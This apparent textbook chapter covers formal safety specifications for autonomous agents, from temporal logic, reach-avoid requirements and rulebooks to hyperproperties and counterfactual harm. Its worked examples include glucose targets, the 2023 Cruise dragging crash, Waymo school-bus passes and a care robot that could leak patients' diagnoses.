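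The established target in diabetes care is HbA1c, a blood value that reflects average glucose over two to three months. The Austrian-German guidance *Diabetes technology (Update 2026)* points out that HbA1c is a good measure of the average but a poor one of lows and swings. Expected cost has the same weakness. Continuous sensors made it practical to also set targets for the time spent at different glucose levels. The Japanese *Consensus statement on novel glucose-related metrics obtained through advanced medical devices* defines time in range as the share of time between 70 and 180 mg/dL, and time below range as the share under 70. Most patients should spend more than 70% of the day in range, while the goal for older or high-risk patients is 50%. Current targets also set stricter limits for more severe lows, with less than 4% of the time below 70 and less than 1% below 54 for most patients.

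If the sensor takes a reading every five minutes, it takes 288 a day, and the 4% limit allows up to 11 of them to be below 70. A patient with one such reading a day is within the limit, but an avoidance constraint that labels every reading below 70 unsafe would count that patient as a failure every day.

If the rule applies to a fixed day, a counter is enough. It records the number of low readings since midnight, from 0 to 11, and the twelfth leads to "violated". With a clock for the time of day, this takes 12 × 288 + 1 = 3,457 memory states. If the rule applies to every 24-hour period, whenever it starts, the memory must record when each recent low reading occurred, as with the earlier limit on doses in a moving window. There are more than 10¹⁹ ways to place up to 11 low readings among the last 287, so the table would be too large to store.

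A rule can instead require only that the share of low readings settle below 4% in the long run. A patient could spend the whole first month below 70 and still satisfy this rule, because enough later months with few low readings would bring the share back down. The rule therefore has no bad prefix for an automaton to detect. Allowing at most 11 low readings on every calendar day is a stricter substitute, since it keeps the long-run share at or below 3.8%.

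A designer must also avoid averaging over patients. An *expected* share of 4% allows one patient in 25 to be low all the time while the other 24 never are. To protect each patient, the designer has to apply the 4% limit within each run and bound the probability that a run exceeds it.

### Measuring the margin

Temporal logic as the earlier examples used it deals in discrete steps and labels that are either true or false. Glucose is a number that varies continuously. Sogokon and colleagues describe signal temporal logic (STL), which compares such numbers with thresholds and gives every temporal operator an interval of real time. For example,

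G[0,24h] (F[0,10min] glucose ≥ 70)

requires that, at every moment of the day, glucose is at or above 70 now or at some point in the next ten minutes. A low may occur, but it must not last.

STL formulas also have a robustness score, which measures the margin by which a run satisfies or violates them. The designer calculates it from the inside out:

- The score of "glucose ≥ 70" at a given time is glucose − 70.
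- "Not" reverses the sign, "and" takes the smaller of two scores, and "or" the larger.
- G takes the lowest score in its interval, and F the highest.

A positive score means that the run satisfies the formula, and a negative score means that it does not. Suppose glucose readings taken five minutes apart are 110, 84, 66, 62, 71 and 95 mg/dL, and glucose then stays at 95. The strict formula G (glucose ≥ 70) has a score of 62 − 70 = −8. The run comes closest to violating the formula with recovery at the third reading. The highest reading in the next ten minutes is 71, so the score is 71 − 70 = +1. The run passes, but a sensor that reads 2 mg/dL too high could have hidden a failure. The verdict cannot change if every reading is off by less than the size of the score.

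The score measures depth at the worst moment and ignores duration. Under the strict formula, a single reading of 50 scores −20 and six hours at 55 score −15, although most doctors would worry more about the six hours. A designer can correct this by adding a signal, L, that counts the minutes below 70 so far that day, and requiring G[0,24h] (L < 57.6), since 4% of a day is 57.6 minutes. The score is then in minutes, so a day with 50 low minutes passes with a score of 7.6, whether they came in one long dip or ten short ones.

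If a formula joins a glucose limit and a dose limit with "and", its score is the smaller of two numbers, one in mg/dL and the other in insulin units, so rescaling either one can change which counts as worse. Each score also describes only a single run, so to compare policies a designer still has to summarize the distribution of scores over runs. The designer can use the probability that the score is negative (which an avoidance bound limits, if the formula is a safety property) or the CVaR of the negated score.

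### Who bears the harm

A law-invariant measure of total harm depends only on how probable each amount of harm is, so it cannot take into account who gets hurt. Philip Koopman, an engineer, and William Widen, a law professor, object to this in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024). They ask readers to imagine that automated driving halves total road deaths but doubles pedestrian deaths.

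Real figures give a sense of the scale. About 40,000 people die on US roads each year, and 7,522 of those who died in 2022 were pedestrians, according to Koopman, in *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, an essay that restates the argument:

| Deaths per year | Today | Imagined | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians | 7,522 | 15,044 | +100% |
| Everyone else | 32,478 | 4,956 | −85% |
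| Total | 40,000 | 20,000 | −50% |

A limit on total deaths at today's level accepts the new system with room to spare. A separate limit for each group, also at today's level, rejects it. For the vehicle's specification, the designer replaces the single label "death" with two, and bounds the probability of each over a trip:

P≤δ₁(F pedestrian death) ∧ P≤δ₂(F other death).

These are ordinary avoidance constraints, so avoidance can express harm to known groups. The designer only has to name the groups in advance and build a model that records who is harmed.

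The hard part is choosing which groups need their own limits. In Koopman's most extreme thought experiment, deaths fall from 40,000 to 10,000, but every victim is a child in a school crossing. The limit on pedestrian deaths rules this out, but it would allow 7,000 such deaths. Adding a limit for children leaves other groups unprotected, such as wheelchair users or road workers, and ten yes-or-no characteristics define 1,024 combinations. There is also less evidence for smaller groups. *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) reports that Americans drive about 74 million miles per road death. If pedestrians make up 19% of the dead, that is one pedestrian death in roughly 390 million miles. Robotaxi companies at the time claimed one to three million miles each.

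Real incidents are harder to interpret than the thought experiments. San Francisco's fire department reported 74 cases of robotaxi interference, 11 of them around the Tenderloin, a small, poor district. Koopman and Widen call this concerning but note that few places in the country have as many emergency calls, so the count alone does not show that robotaxis increased the district's share of the risk.

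### Safety as a list of constraints

ISO 26262, the main standard for the safety of electronics in road vehicles, defines safety as the absence of unreasonable risk, and risk as a combination of the probability and severity of harm. Koopman and Widen propose that a system should count as acceptably safe only if it meets all its safety constraints, the limits that stakeholders set on risk or other aspects of the system. One would be a limit on total harm. They also extend "risk" to patterns of losses, weighted by how much these matter to the people affected.

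The pattern of failures can matter even when nobody's individual risk changes. Suppose a city has 1,000 robotaxis and each has a 0.1% chance of getting stranded on a given day. If they fail independently, an average of one car fails per day, rising to about 3.5 on the worst 5% of days. If an overloaded phone network instead strands all of them together once in 1,000 days, the daily average is still one, but the average over the worst 5% of days is 20. The same bound on each car's risk holds in both cases. Mass strandings have happened in San Francisco, and reports blamed one on a concert that overloaded the mobile network.

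The definition requires a list of constraints but doesn't specify what belongs on the list or who may add to it. A long enough list may be impossible to satisfy, as with the cart that had to make 30% of its deliveries within 20 steps. If that happened with automated vehicles, none would be acceptable, and human drivers would stay on the road even though they may break several of the same constraints.

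### Should total harm decide?

Koopman and Widen quote a researcher's example of an automated vehicle that kills 1,000 fewer car occupants and 100 more pedestrians. The case for accepting it is that 900 fewer people die overall. If a regulator kept the vehicle off the road, the deaths it would have prevented would matter as much as the pedestrians' deaths, even though nobody could name the people it would have saved. Most people are also sometimes pedestrians and sometimes passengers, and someone who doesn't know which they will be in a fatal crash should prefer the lower total. On this view, a rule that no group's risk may rise treats today's distribution of deaths as an entitlement, although nobody chose it for being fair.

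One objection to accepting more risk for some people in exchange for a lower total is that those people may gain nothing. In Koopman's example, affluent passengers ride without risk while pedestrians who can't afford a robotaxi face three times the danger. A total, however it is weighted, allows the passengers' gains to outweigh the pedestrians' losses. The European Commission's 2020 ethics report on automated vehicles recommends that no category of road user should face a greater risk of harm, even if the total falls. Criminal law doesn't offset one life against others either, so a driver who has saved a thousand people must still answer for killing one.

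Koopman also predicts that the public will not accept vehicles that shift risk onto vulnerable people. He may well be right, but he supports this mainly with thought experiments that he calls extreme, and public anger does not by itself prove that a policy is wrong.

The two positions conflict less often than the examples suggest, because the examples present a finished vehicle to accept or reject. During design, engineers usually have other options, such as making the vehicle drive more slowly near crossings, that give up some of the gain for occupants to spare pedestrians. With a limit for each group, the designer has to look for these options, and the trade-off curve between the two limits shows how many fewer occupants' lives are saved as the limit for pedestrians is tightened. If that number is small, even someone who counts only total harm loses little by accepting the pedestrian limit.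 A strict ban on any increase in pedestrians' risk is hard to defend if the number is large, and Koopman's own wording, which rules out only a "substantive" increase in risk to a group, leaves room for a small one.

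## What if safety requires the agent to act?

An agent that never acts, such as a hospital cart that stays in the pharmacy or an infusion pump that never starts, satisfies many avoidance constraints. But the patient still needs the medicine, and going without it may do more harm than a bump from the cart.

### Reaching a goal without harm on the way

The usual remedy is a reach-avoid requirement, under which the agent has to reach a goal and stay out of unsafe states until it gets there. For the cart, this is

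P≥0.95(¬collision U delivered).

The strong "until" requires a delivery, so a cart that stays in the pharmacy satisfies the inner condition with probability zero. A cart that takes the service wing satisfies it with probability 97%, and so passes. Sogokon and colleagues give the example of a swarm of drones that must fly to a new location without colliding.

The requirement applies only until arrival, so a cart that delivers at step 30 and hits someone on the way back at step 35 has satisfied it. Sogokon and colleagues also give a stricter version for continuous time, F[0,T] target ∧ G[0,T] safe, which requires the system to stay safe until time T even if it reaches the target early.

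The single threshold accepts both a cart that collides on 5% of its trips and one that never collides but stays at home on 5% of them. Only the second cart meets separate limits such as P≥0.97(G ¬collision) ∧ P≥0.9(F delivered).

An avoidance constraint cannot express "eventually", even with extra memory. A cart that has waited in the pharmacy for any number of steps may still deliver, so the constraint's automaton must accept every finite wait. It therefore also accepts a cart that waits forever.

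Blocking dangerous actions doesn't solve the problem either. In *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability*, Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu (2025) study shields for reach-avoid requirements. Such a shield keeps the agent out of unsafe states and dead ends, where it can no longer reach the goal safely. For the cart, a flat battery halfway to the ward would be a dead end. But the shield permits the cart to wait in the pharmacy at every step, because it can still deliver later. Carr and colleagues note that a shield cannot force an agent to visit the goal, although under mild assumptions the agent will get there. For instance, the cart will eventually set off if it chooses at random among the permitted actions.

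### What a deadline changes

Adding a deadline turns the requirement into avoidance, with a countdown as the memory. It also makes the probability easy to define. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Control Synthesis for Stochastic Systems with Safety and Reach-Avoid Specifications*, consider each step up to the deadline and take the probability that the agent first arrives at that step, having been safe until then. The sum of these is the reach-avoid probability. The cart always takes 10 steps by one route and 30 by the other, so the best it can achieve is:

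| Deadline in steps | Highest probability of a safe delivery in time | Route |
|---|---|---|
| 9 or fewer | 0 | none |
| 10 to 29 | 90.4% | main corridor |
| 30 or more | 97.0% | service wing |

Setting the deadline too tight can make the agent more dangerous. With a deadline of 29 steps, no policy can meet the hospital's 95% requirement. If the designer then asks for the highest achievable probability instead, the cart always takes the main corridor, with three times the collision risk.

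A deadline can also make certain success impossible. Suppose the cart needs a lift that arrives with probability 10% at each step. If the cart keeps waiting, the lift eventually arrives with probability 1, but the probability that it arrives within 30 steps is 1 − 0.9³⁰, or 95.8%. Reaching 99% requires a deadline of at least 44 steps, and no deadline gives 100%, so the designer can't require both certainty and a deadline.

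Under P≥0.95(¬collision U≤30 delivered), a run fails if the cart has not made its delivery by step 30, and nothing the cart does afterwards can change that. From step 31, the specification therefore gives a late cart no incentive to finish the delivery or even to avoid a collision. The designer can cover late collisions with a separate limit on collisions at any time, and late deliveries with a second, later deadline that has its own probability.

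### Training an agent to reach its goal

In *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, Pan, Wu and colleagues (2026) train agents to reach a goal safely with probability at least p while keeping costs such as energy use low. Their motivating example is a warehouse vehicle that must reach a loading dock without hitting workers or wasting its battery. The probability requirement applies in every state from which some policy could meet it, not only at the start. In other states, the agent only tries to raise its chance of success.

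An agent that is penalized for every step can avoid the penalty by staying where it is. If its only other feedback comes from reaching the goal, it may never discover that going there is worthwhile. Pan and colleagues therefore give each state a score, which is 1 at the goal and −1 in an unsafe state. In any other state, the score is γ times the average score of the next states, but never less than a floor that the designer can vary from state to state. A floor that rises towards the goal gives the agent some guidance before its first success. Whenever a state's score is positive, the true probability of safely reaching the goal from that state is at least as high as the score.

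This lower bound can be far too cautious, because the discount factor γ shrinks it at every step. With γ = 0.99, a policy that always reaches the goal safely after 69 steps scores just under 0.5. Pan and colleagues correct this by dividing the score by the average of γᵀ over successful runs, where T is the number of steps to the goal. The corrected score for this policy is 1. They do not treat the corrected score as a certified bound, and neural networks estimate both numbers during training.

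Because unsafe states score −1 instead of 0, the threshold can be stricter than it looks. If an agent one step from the goal has a 75% chance of reaching it and otherwise enters an unsafe state, its corrected score is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. A threshold of 0.5 therefore requires a 75% chance of success here.

The experiments are simulations with p = 0.5. With the same amount of training, the new method reached the goal safely in 78.5% of runs in a navigation task and 88.7% in a fixed-wing aircraft task, compared with 62.3% and 74.0% for RC-PPO, an earlier reach-avoid method. Two more tasks used a one-legged and a two-legged robot, with 10% random noise added to the actions. In these tasks, Pan and colleagues compared their score with a version that gives no feedback before the goal. Success rose from 32% to 94% for the one-legged robot and from 44% to 80% for the two-legged one.

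They also varied p for the one-legged robot. At p = 0 it became almost stationary, with minimal cost and very little success. Even a weak requirement was enough to get it moving, and values between 0.1 and 0.7 gave high success at moderate cost. Values of 0.8 and above raised the cost sharply for little gain. The success rates are still low for any agent working near people, since an 80% success rate means that one run in five fails. The theory guarantees convergence only to a local optimum of the substitute objective, and the algorithm does not enforce the requirement during learning.

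### The Cruise collision of October 2023

Safety may also depend on what the agent does after an accident, when a real vehicle is still on the road and someone may be underneath it. An avoidance constraint treats every run that has entered an unsafe state as the same failure, and many models, including the cart's, end the run there.

At about 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), was waiting at a red light in San Francisco beside a Nissan with a human driver. When the light turned green, both cars crossed Market Street. A pedestrian was crossing the far side of the junction against the signal. She had passed through the Cruise car's lane and paused in the Nissan's. The Nissan hit her without braking and threw her into the path of the Cruise car.

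Cruise hired Exponent, an engineering consultancy, to reconstruct what followed. Cruise (2024) filed a redacted version of Exponent's analysis with a California regulator, together with a law firm's report on the company's own conduct. The times below count from the moment the Cruise car hit the pedestrian:

| Seconds | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the pedestrian at about 22 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane |
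| −0.25 | The Cruise car starts to brake and steer |
| 0 | It hits her at 18.6 mph |
| 0.23 | Its left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | It comes to a stop |
| 1.83 | It moves off again, with her underneath |
| 3.8 | Traction control intervenes as her body resists the motion |
| 5.8 | It detects a mismatch in its wheel speeds and begins an immediate stop |
| 8.8 | It stops for good, about 20 feet further on |

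The car could have avoided her altogether only if it had commanded its brakes by the moment she landed. Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver probably couldn't have avoided the collision either, but that an attentive driver would have noticed an impact and not have driven on without checking.

The car drove on because its software misclassified the collision. It was programmed to make an emergency stop and stay there after a more serious collision, but to pull over to the outermost lane, out of the traffic, after a less serious one. Just before the impact, the laser sensors used to locate the collision detected only the pedestrian's raised leg, which pointed towards the next lane. The software therefore classified the collision as a side impact, and the car tried to pull over. It was already in the outermost lane, but a map error kept the software from detecting this. The side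 camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout, but the software never recognized a person under the car.

The pedestrian was seriously injured. On 24 October the California Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits, partly because, it said, Cruise had not disclosed the dragging when the two met the day after the crash. According to the law firm's report, more than 100 Cruise employees had been told of the dragging before the meetings with officials that day. Cruise played or tried to play the full video in those meetings, but a poor internet connection probably spoiled it in three of them, and nobody pointed out what it showed. The version shown to journalists ended before the Cruise car reached the pedestrian.

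The law firm found no proof of intent to deceive. However, its clients were Cruise and GM, and Smith (2024) observes in a commentary for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society that the report describes Cruise's internal discussions at length but none of GM's.

Cruise paused its driverless fleet and recalled the software in all 950 vehicles, according to its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023). The company announced that its chief executive had left, and that nine others, including leaders of its legal and safety teams, had left in December. In September 2024, Cruise agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty, Chapman (2024) reported in *GM's Cruise hit with fine and consent order for crash*. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, imposed the penalty for incomplete crash reports. According to NHTSA, two of the reports left out the dragging.

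### Requirements that begin at the moment of contact

A designer who wants to prevent such dragging might limit its probability over all trips. Suppose a car hits a pedestrian once in a million trips, and the designer requires

P≤0.00001(F (contact ∧ F drag)),

which allows contact followed by dragging in one trip out of 100,000. The car meets this limit ten times over even if it drags every person it hits, because contact itself is so rare.

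In its recall filing, Cruise estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur with the faulty software once every 10 million to 100 million miles. If a trip averages five miles, that is once every 2 million to 20 million trips, so the software would also have been well within the limit by Cruise's own estimate.

Tightening the limit helps only while the rate of contact stays the same. If contact occurs on one trip in a million, a limit of one dragging per 100 million trips allows dragging after 1% of contacts. If the car moves to a busier city and contacts become ten times as common, the same limit allows dragging after only 0.1% of them. If better sensors instead make contacts a hundred times rarer, the limit allows dragging after every contact.

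The designer can instead set a limit that applies from the moment of contact:

P≥1(G(¬contact ∨ P≥0.99(¬drag W cleared))).

Here "cleared" means that someone has confirmed the car can move safely, and "drag" means that the car moves off with a person underneath after its first stop, since the definition has to exclude braking distance. Whenever contact occurs, the car must have at least a 99% chance of not dragging anyone before it has been cleared. The weak "until" lets the car wait indefinitely if nobody comes to clear it. The formula is nested, and its requirement is the same however rare contact is.

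The label "contact" must hold only at the moment of impact. If it also held while the person was under the car, the outer bound of 1 would rule out any chance of dragging, just as it ruled out any chance of a crash for the drone, and the 0.99 would have no effect.

One could also limit the share of contacts that lead to dragging, by requiring that Pr(contact and drag) be at most 1% of Pr(contact). But the car could then meet the limit by hitting more people. If two out of 100 contacts end in dragging, the car could halve the share to 1% by gently bumping another 100 people without dragging them. The nested formula doesn't reward this, because the car must meet the 99% requirement from every state in which contact occurs.

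In the Cruise case, whether a car meets the specification can depend on how finely the model distinguishes those states. If all impacts lead to the same state, a car meets the specification even if it drags everyone its sensors can't locate, provided they make up less than 1% of the people it hits. To rule this out, the model needs a separate state for impacts in which the car has lost track of the person.

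A requirement of this kind is also easier to test than a limit over all trips. At one contact per million trips, it would take 300 million trips to observe 300 contacts. On a test track or in a simulator, engineers can start each run at the impact. If a car passes all of 299 independent tests, they can be 95% confident that its success rate is above 99%. This assumes that the tests resemble real impacts. A list of test cases drawn up before October 2023 might well have left out a pedestrian thrown from another car.

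The conditional formula does not limit how often the car hits people, so it has to accompany an ordinary bound on the probability of contact. It also does not require the car to do anything useful after stopping. A designer could add that the car must alert its remote staff within a few seconds, again with a probability that applies from the moment of contact. Cruise's pull-over manoeuvre had a legitimate purpose, since a car stopped in a traffic lane can cause a second crash. Cruise's description of the defect, quoted by NHTSA, was that the car might pull over "instead of remaining stationary" when pulling over was the wrong response.

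### Stopping for school buses

Some duties apply even when breaking them would probably hurt nobody. In the United States, drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that is letting children on or off with its red lights flashing and stop sign extended, whether or not they can see a child in the road.

In September 2025, a driverless Waymo car drove around a stopped school bus in Atlanta, and NHTSA opened an inquiry the following month. The school district in Austin, Texas, counted 19 illegal passes by Waymo cars in the first months of the school year, some of them after the company had updated its software to prevent them. Waymo recalled the software in about 3,000 vehicles in December, and the National Transportation Safety Board opened a second federal investigation in January 2026.

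A bound on collisions would hardly have registered any of this. If each pass had a one-in-a-million chance of hitting a child, all 19 together would add about 0.002% to the expected number of collisions. The duty needs a label of its own, and then it becomes an ordinary avoidance requirement, G ¬(passing ∧ bus_signal). But stopped school buses are rare on most trips, which leads to the same problem as with dragging. If a car meets one on one trip in 1,000, it can pass every bus it meets and still obey the rule on 99.9% of trips. The designer can again use the conditional form:

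P≥1(G(¬bus_ahead ∨ P≥0.999(¬pass W signal_off))),

where "bus_ahead" marks the moment at which the car comes up to a stopped bus. Whether Waymo's cars came close to such a standard depends on how many stopped buses they met, which the count of 19 doesn't reveal.

The rule that a car must stop for the bus is useful because even a car with good sensors can be wrong when it calculates that the road is clear. In San Francisco, the Cruise car accurately tracked the Nissan and the pedestrian until the Nissan hit the pedestrian, but even at that moment it did not predict that either would enter its path. Exponent lists this failure of anticipation as a contributing factor. A child who steps out from behind a bus is just as hard to predict, and stopping removes the need to predict it.

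### When an agent cannot keep every rule

Rules like these can conflict. Suppose a car has stopped behind a school bus and an ambulance comes up behind the car. The car can wait, which blocks the ambulance for 40 seconds, or creep past the bus, which blocks it for only 5. If the specification joins both rules with "and", either choice is a failure, and the specification gives no basis for preferring one over the other.

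In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019), Censi, Slutsky and colleagues propose ranking the rules by priority, an approach they developed at nuTonomy, a company that built self-driving cars. Each rule in a rulebook gives every run a score of zero or more for how badly the run violates it. The designer ranks the rules but may leave some pairs unranked. One run is at least as good as another if, for every rule it violates more, there is a higher-priority rule it violates less.

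| Run | Passes the bus | Seconds the ambulance is blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 40 |
| Creep past | 1 | 5 |

Waiting is better if the bus rule has priority, and creeping past is better if the ambulance rule does. If the designer leaves the two rules unranked, neither run is better, and the car may do either.

Strict priority allows no trade-offs. With the bus rule on top, the car would wait even if the ambulance were stuck for 40 minutes. A designer who finds this absurd can split the ambulance rule in two, ranking "never block an ambulance for more than a minute" above the bus rule and a rule against shorter delays below it.

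Priorities can also produce an agent that never moves again. A rulebook ranks individual runs, but a designer choosing a policy has to compare probabilities. Suppose the hospital's first priority is the lowest possible risk of collision and its second is delivery. The service wing has a risk of 3.0% and staying in the pharmacy has none, so the cart stays, and the second priority never affects the choice. The designer can fix this by counting only the risk above a limit as a violation. With a limit of 5%, both options score zero on the first rule, so the cart takes the service wing to make the delivery.

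The main objection to rulebooks is that someone has to choose the order. Putting the school bus before the ambulance is a judgement about whose safety comes first, and an engineer at a car company has no special authority to make it. Censi and colleagues partly answer this objection by showing which changes to a rulebook preserve its existing rankings, such as adding a rule at the lowest priority or ranking two unranked rules. A regulator could therefore set a few priorities by law and let manufacturers set the rest without overturning them. Manufacturers would still make the judgement for any pair of rules the regulator left unranked.

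Even if nobody ranks the rules, a car stuck between a bus and an ambulance will still do something, and what it does will depend on penalty weights or on details of the code that few people outside the company can examine. The case for an explicit ranking is that a regulator, or a parent in Austin, can read it and object before the car has to act on it.

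## Which requirements cannot be judged one run at a time?

Each rule in a rulebook scores a single run, but some requirements concern how an agent's runs compare with one another. For example, a city may want robotaxis to pose equal risk to rich and poor districts. Michael Clarkson and Fred Schneider named such requirements *hyperproperties*. A hyperproperty classifies whole sets of runs, rather than single runs, as acceptable or unacceptable, so a run that looks harmless by itself can belong to an unacceptable set. LTL generally cannot express these requirements because it ignores dependencies between runs, as *A Temporal Logic for Hyperproperties* (2013) points out.

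### A robot that gives away a diagnosis

Suppose a care robot brings medicine to patients' rooms through either the east or the west corridor. Some patients have HIV, and the hospital doesn't want visitors to learn which ones. The HIV drugs are in a cabinet in the east corridor, so the robot's policy is:

| Patient's diagnosis | East corridor | West corridor | Risk of collision |
|---|---|---|---|
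| HIV | 90% | 10% | 0 |
| Another condition | 20% | 80% | 0 |

The robot never enters an unsafe state, so it satisfies even P≥1(G ¬collision). But a visitor can learn a lot about a patient from the robot's route. Suppose the visitor knows that 10% of patients have HIV and sees the robot take the east corridor to a patient's room. Out of 1,000 patients, the robot would go east for 90 of the 100 with HIV and for 180 of the other 900. The chance that this patient has HIV is 90/270, or 33%. If the robot chooses its route independently each day and goes east three days in a row, the chance rises to 91%.

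To keep the diagnosis secret, the robot has to take each corridor with the same probability whatever the diagnosis. Tossing a fair coin before every trip achieves this. But the leaking policy can produce exactly the same runs as the coin toss, since under both the robot sometimes goes east and sometimes west for each diagnosis. A check that looks at runs one at a time cannot reject the leaking policy without also rejecting the coin toss, because the two differ only in how often each run occurs.

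Separate bounds on the probabilities for each diagnosis come closer to expressing the requirement. The hospital could require the robot to go east on exactly 50% of trips for both diagnoses, but this is stricter than necessary, because 30% for both would keep the secret just as well. Let x be the probability of going east for a patient with HIV, and y the probability for anyone else. The requirement is x = y, which is a diagonal line across the square of possible pairs (x, y). A bound on x or y alone cuts the square vertically or horizontally, so any finite combination of such bounds describes a finite number of rectangles. A rectangle that lies entirely on the diagonal is a single point, so no finite combination of these bounds can describe the whole diagonal.

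### Comparing probabilities in HyperPCTL

Ábrahám and Bonakdarpour (2018), in *HyperPCTL*, extended PCTL so that a formula can refer to several starting states and compare the probabilities from each. In their notation, the hospital's requirement is

∀σ ∀σ′ ((start_σ ∧ start_σ′) → P(F east_σ) = P(F east_σ′)).

The symbol ∀ means "for every", and σ and σ′ stand for states. The label "start" marks the states in which the robot receives an order, one for each diagnosis, and east_σ refers to the run that begins in σ. The formula requires the robot to go east with the same probability from every starting state. Because the robot always takes one of the two corridors, the probabilities of going west are also equal.

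The formula can be true even if the robot behaves differently from the two states. In an example by Ábrahám and Bonakdarpour, the probability of reaching a target is 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.2 from one starting state and 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2 from the other. Both equal 0.44, so the formula is true.

Nested probability bounds cannot replace such comparisons in general. *Statistical Model Checking for Hyperproperties* (2019) proves that HyperPCTL\*, an extension of the logic, can express requirements on Markov chains that PCTL\*, the corresponding extension of PCTL, cannot. (A Markov chain is what remains of an MDP once the policy is fixed.)

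The formula for the care robot covers only its choice of corridor. If the robot leaves immediately for patients with HIV but waits ten minutes for everyone else, a visitor who times it can still learn the diagnosis. Ábrahám and Bonakdarpour also give a formula for a stricter requirement, probabilistic noninterference. It requires that, at every step, the probability of anything an onlooker can see be the same whatever the secret is.

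A hospital might instead accept a small leak in return for faster deliveries. Differential privacy, which HyperPCTL can also express, limits how much more probable an observation may be under one secret than under another. Ábrahám and Bonakdarpour illustrate this with a survey about an embarrassing activity. Each respondent tosses a coin and answers truthfully if it lands tails. If it lands heads, they toss again and say "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. Someone who has done the activity says "yes" with probability 3/4, and someone who hasn't does so with probability 1/4, so either answer is at most three times as likely from one as from the other.

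The robot can copy this method. On half of its trips, it takes the corridor that suits the patient, and on the other half it picks one at random, so it goes east on 75% of trips for patients with HIV and 25% of trips for other patients. One trip through the east corridor raises the visitor's estimate of the chance that the patient has HIV from 10% to only 25%, but three in a row raise it to 75%. Limiting how much each trip reveals therefore doesn't protect a patient who stays for weeks.

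To check a formula with two starting states, Ábrahám and Bonakdarpour's algorithm runs two independent copies of the Markov chain side by side. A chain with 10,000 states becomes one with 100 million states, one for each pair. For a fixed formula, the running time is polynomial in the size of the original chain, but the number of combined states grows exponentially with the number of starting states the formula compares.

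### Finding a policy that keeps the secret

Ábrahám and Bonakdarpour left MDPs, where the policy is not yet fixed, to later work. The general problem turned out to be undecidable, meaning no algorithm can solve it for every formula and every MDP. But Gerlach, Winkler and colleagues (2025) showed in *Efficient Probabilistic Model Checking for Relational Reachability* that comparing the probabilities of reaching certain states is much easier.

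Their method finds the lowest and highest possible difference between the probabilities. Suppose the robot must go east on 30% of trips to patients with HIV and west on 40% of trips to other patients, and is otherwise free to choose. Then x can range from 0.3 to 1, and y from 0 to 0.6. The difference x − y is lowest at 0.3 − 0.6 = −0.3 and highest at 1 − 0 = 1. Because zero lies between these values, a mixture of the two extreme policies makes the probabilities equal. The robot follows the policy with the lowest difference on 10/13 of its trips and the other policy on the rest. It then goes east on about 46% of trips for both diagnoses. If patients with HIV needed the east corridor on 70% of trips, the lowest difference would be 0.1, and no policy could hide the diagnosis.

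This takes polynomial time if the number of probabilities in the comparison is fixed and the policy may use memory and randomness. If the policy can use neither, deciding whether two probabilities can be equal is NP-complete, so there is probably no efficient algorithm. With neither, the care robot makes the same choice whenever it is free to choose, so x can only be 30% or 100%, y can only be 0% or 60%, and the two can never be equal.

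In *Tractable Hyperproperties for MDPs*, Gerlach, Winkler and colleagues (2026) extend the theory to several comparisons at once and to events that must recur forever. They also tested a prototype for single comparisons on a laptop. In one benchmark, a robot crosses a grid while a janitor may block its way, and the prototype must determine whether the janitor can change the robot's chance of arriving. The prototype took 6 or 7 seconds on a model of about a million states, while an older tool had not finished after an hour. On another benchmark, the prototype ran out of time at 250,000 states. All the tests used models, and neither paper reports a working robot that follows a policy computed this way.

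According to the 2026 paper, no existing query with several separate limits can express that two probabilities are equal. A designer who is free to change the model can get around this. Let the care robot's model begin with a fair coin toss that decides whether the patient has HIV, regardless of how common HIV really is. Call a trip *typical* if the robot goes east for a patient with HIV or west for anyone else, and *atypical* otherwise. The probability of a typical trip is

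x/2 + (1 − y)/2 = 1/2 + (x − y)/2,

which is one half exactly when x = y. The hospital can therefore require

P≥0.5(G ¬typical) ∧ P≥0.5(G ¬atypical).

These are two ordinary avoidance constraints. The argument about rectangles does not apply to them because each one limits a mixture of x and y. So although separate bounds for each diagnosis cannot express the requirement, it can be expressed, awkwardly, once the model includes the coin.

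### Harm compared with what would have happened

Some requirements compare a run with what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, describe a disease that kills half of untreated patients, and two treatments for it. One, which we can call the mild drug, cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest. The other, the harsh drug, cures 80% and kills the rest. Among 100 typical patients, the results are:

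| | Mild drug: survive | Mild drug: die | Harsh drug: survive | Harsh drug: die |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 who would survive untreated | 50 | 0 | 40 | 10 |
| 50 who would die untreated | 30 | 20 | 40 | 10 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 80 | 20 |

Both drugs have a survival rate of 80%, but the harsh drug kills 10 people who would have lived without it, while the mild drug kills nobody. Richens and colleagues say doctors systematically prefer the mild drug for this reason.

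They define the expected harm of an action by comparing it with a default action, in this case no treatment:

harm = E[max(0, U(default) − U(actual))].

U measures the patient's outcome, with 1 for survival and 0 for death. Because of the maximum, a benefit to one patient doesn't cancel harm to another. The expected harm is 0 for the mild drug and 0.1 for the harsh one. The expected benefit, defined the other way round, is 0.3 and 0.4 respectively. Benefit minus harm is 0.3 for both drugs, the gain in survival over no treatment.

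Outcome probabilities alone cannot distinguish the drugs, because nobody can observe the same patient both with and without treatment. In a clinical trial, 80% of patients would survive with either drug and 50% without treatment. These figures are compatible with any harm from 0 to 0.2, because none, some or all of the 20 patients in 100 who die after treatment might have lived without it.

HyperPCTL doesn't solve this problem, because it compares *independent* runs. If we pair a treated patient with a separate untreated one, the chance that the treated patient dies and the untreated one lives is 0.2 × 0.5 = 10% for both drugs, but the right answer for the mild drug is zero.

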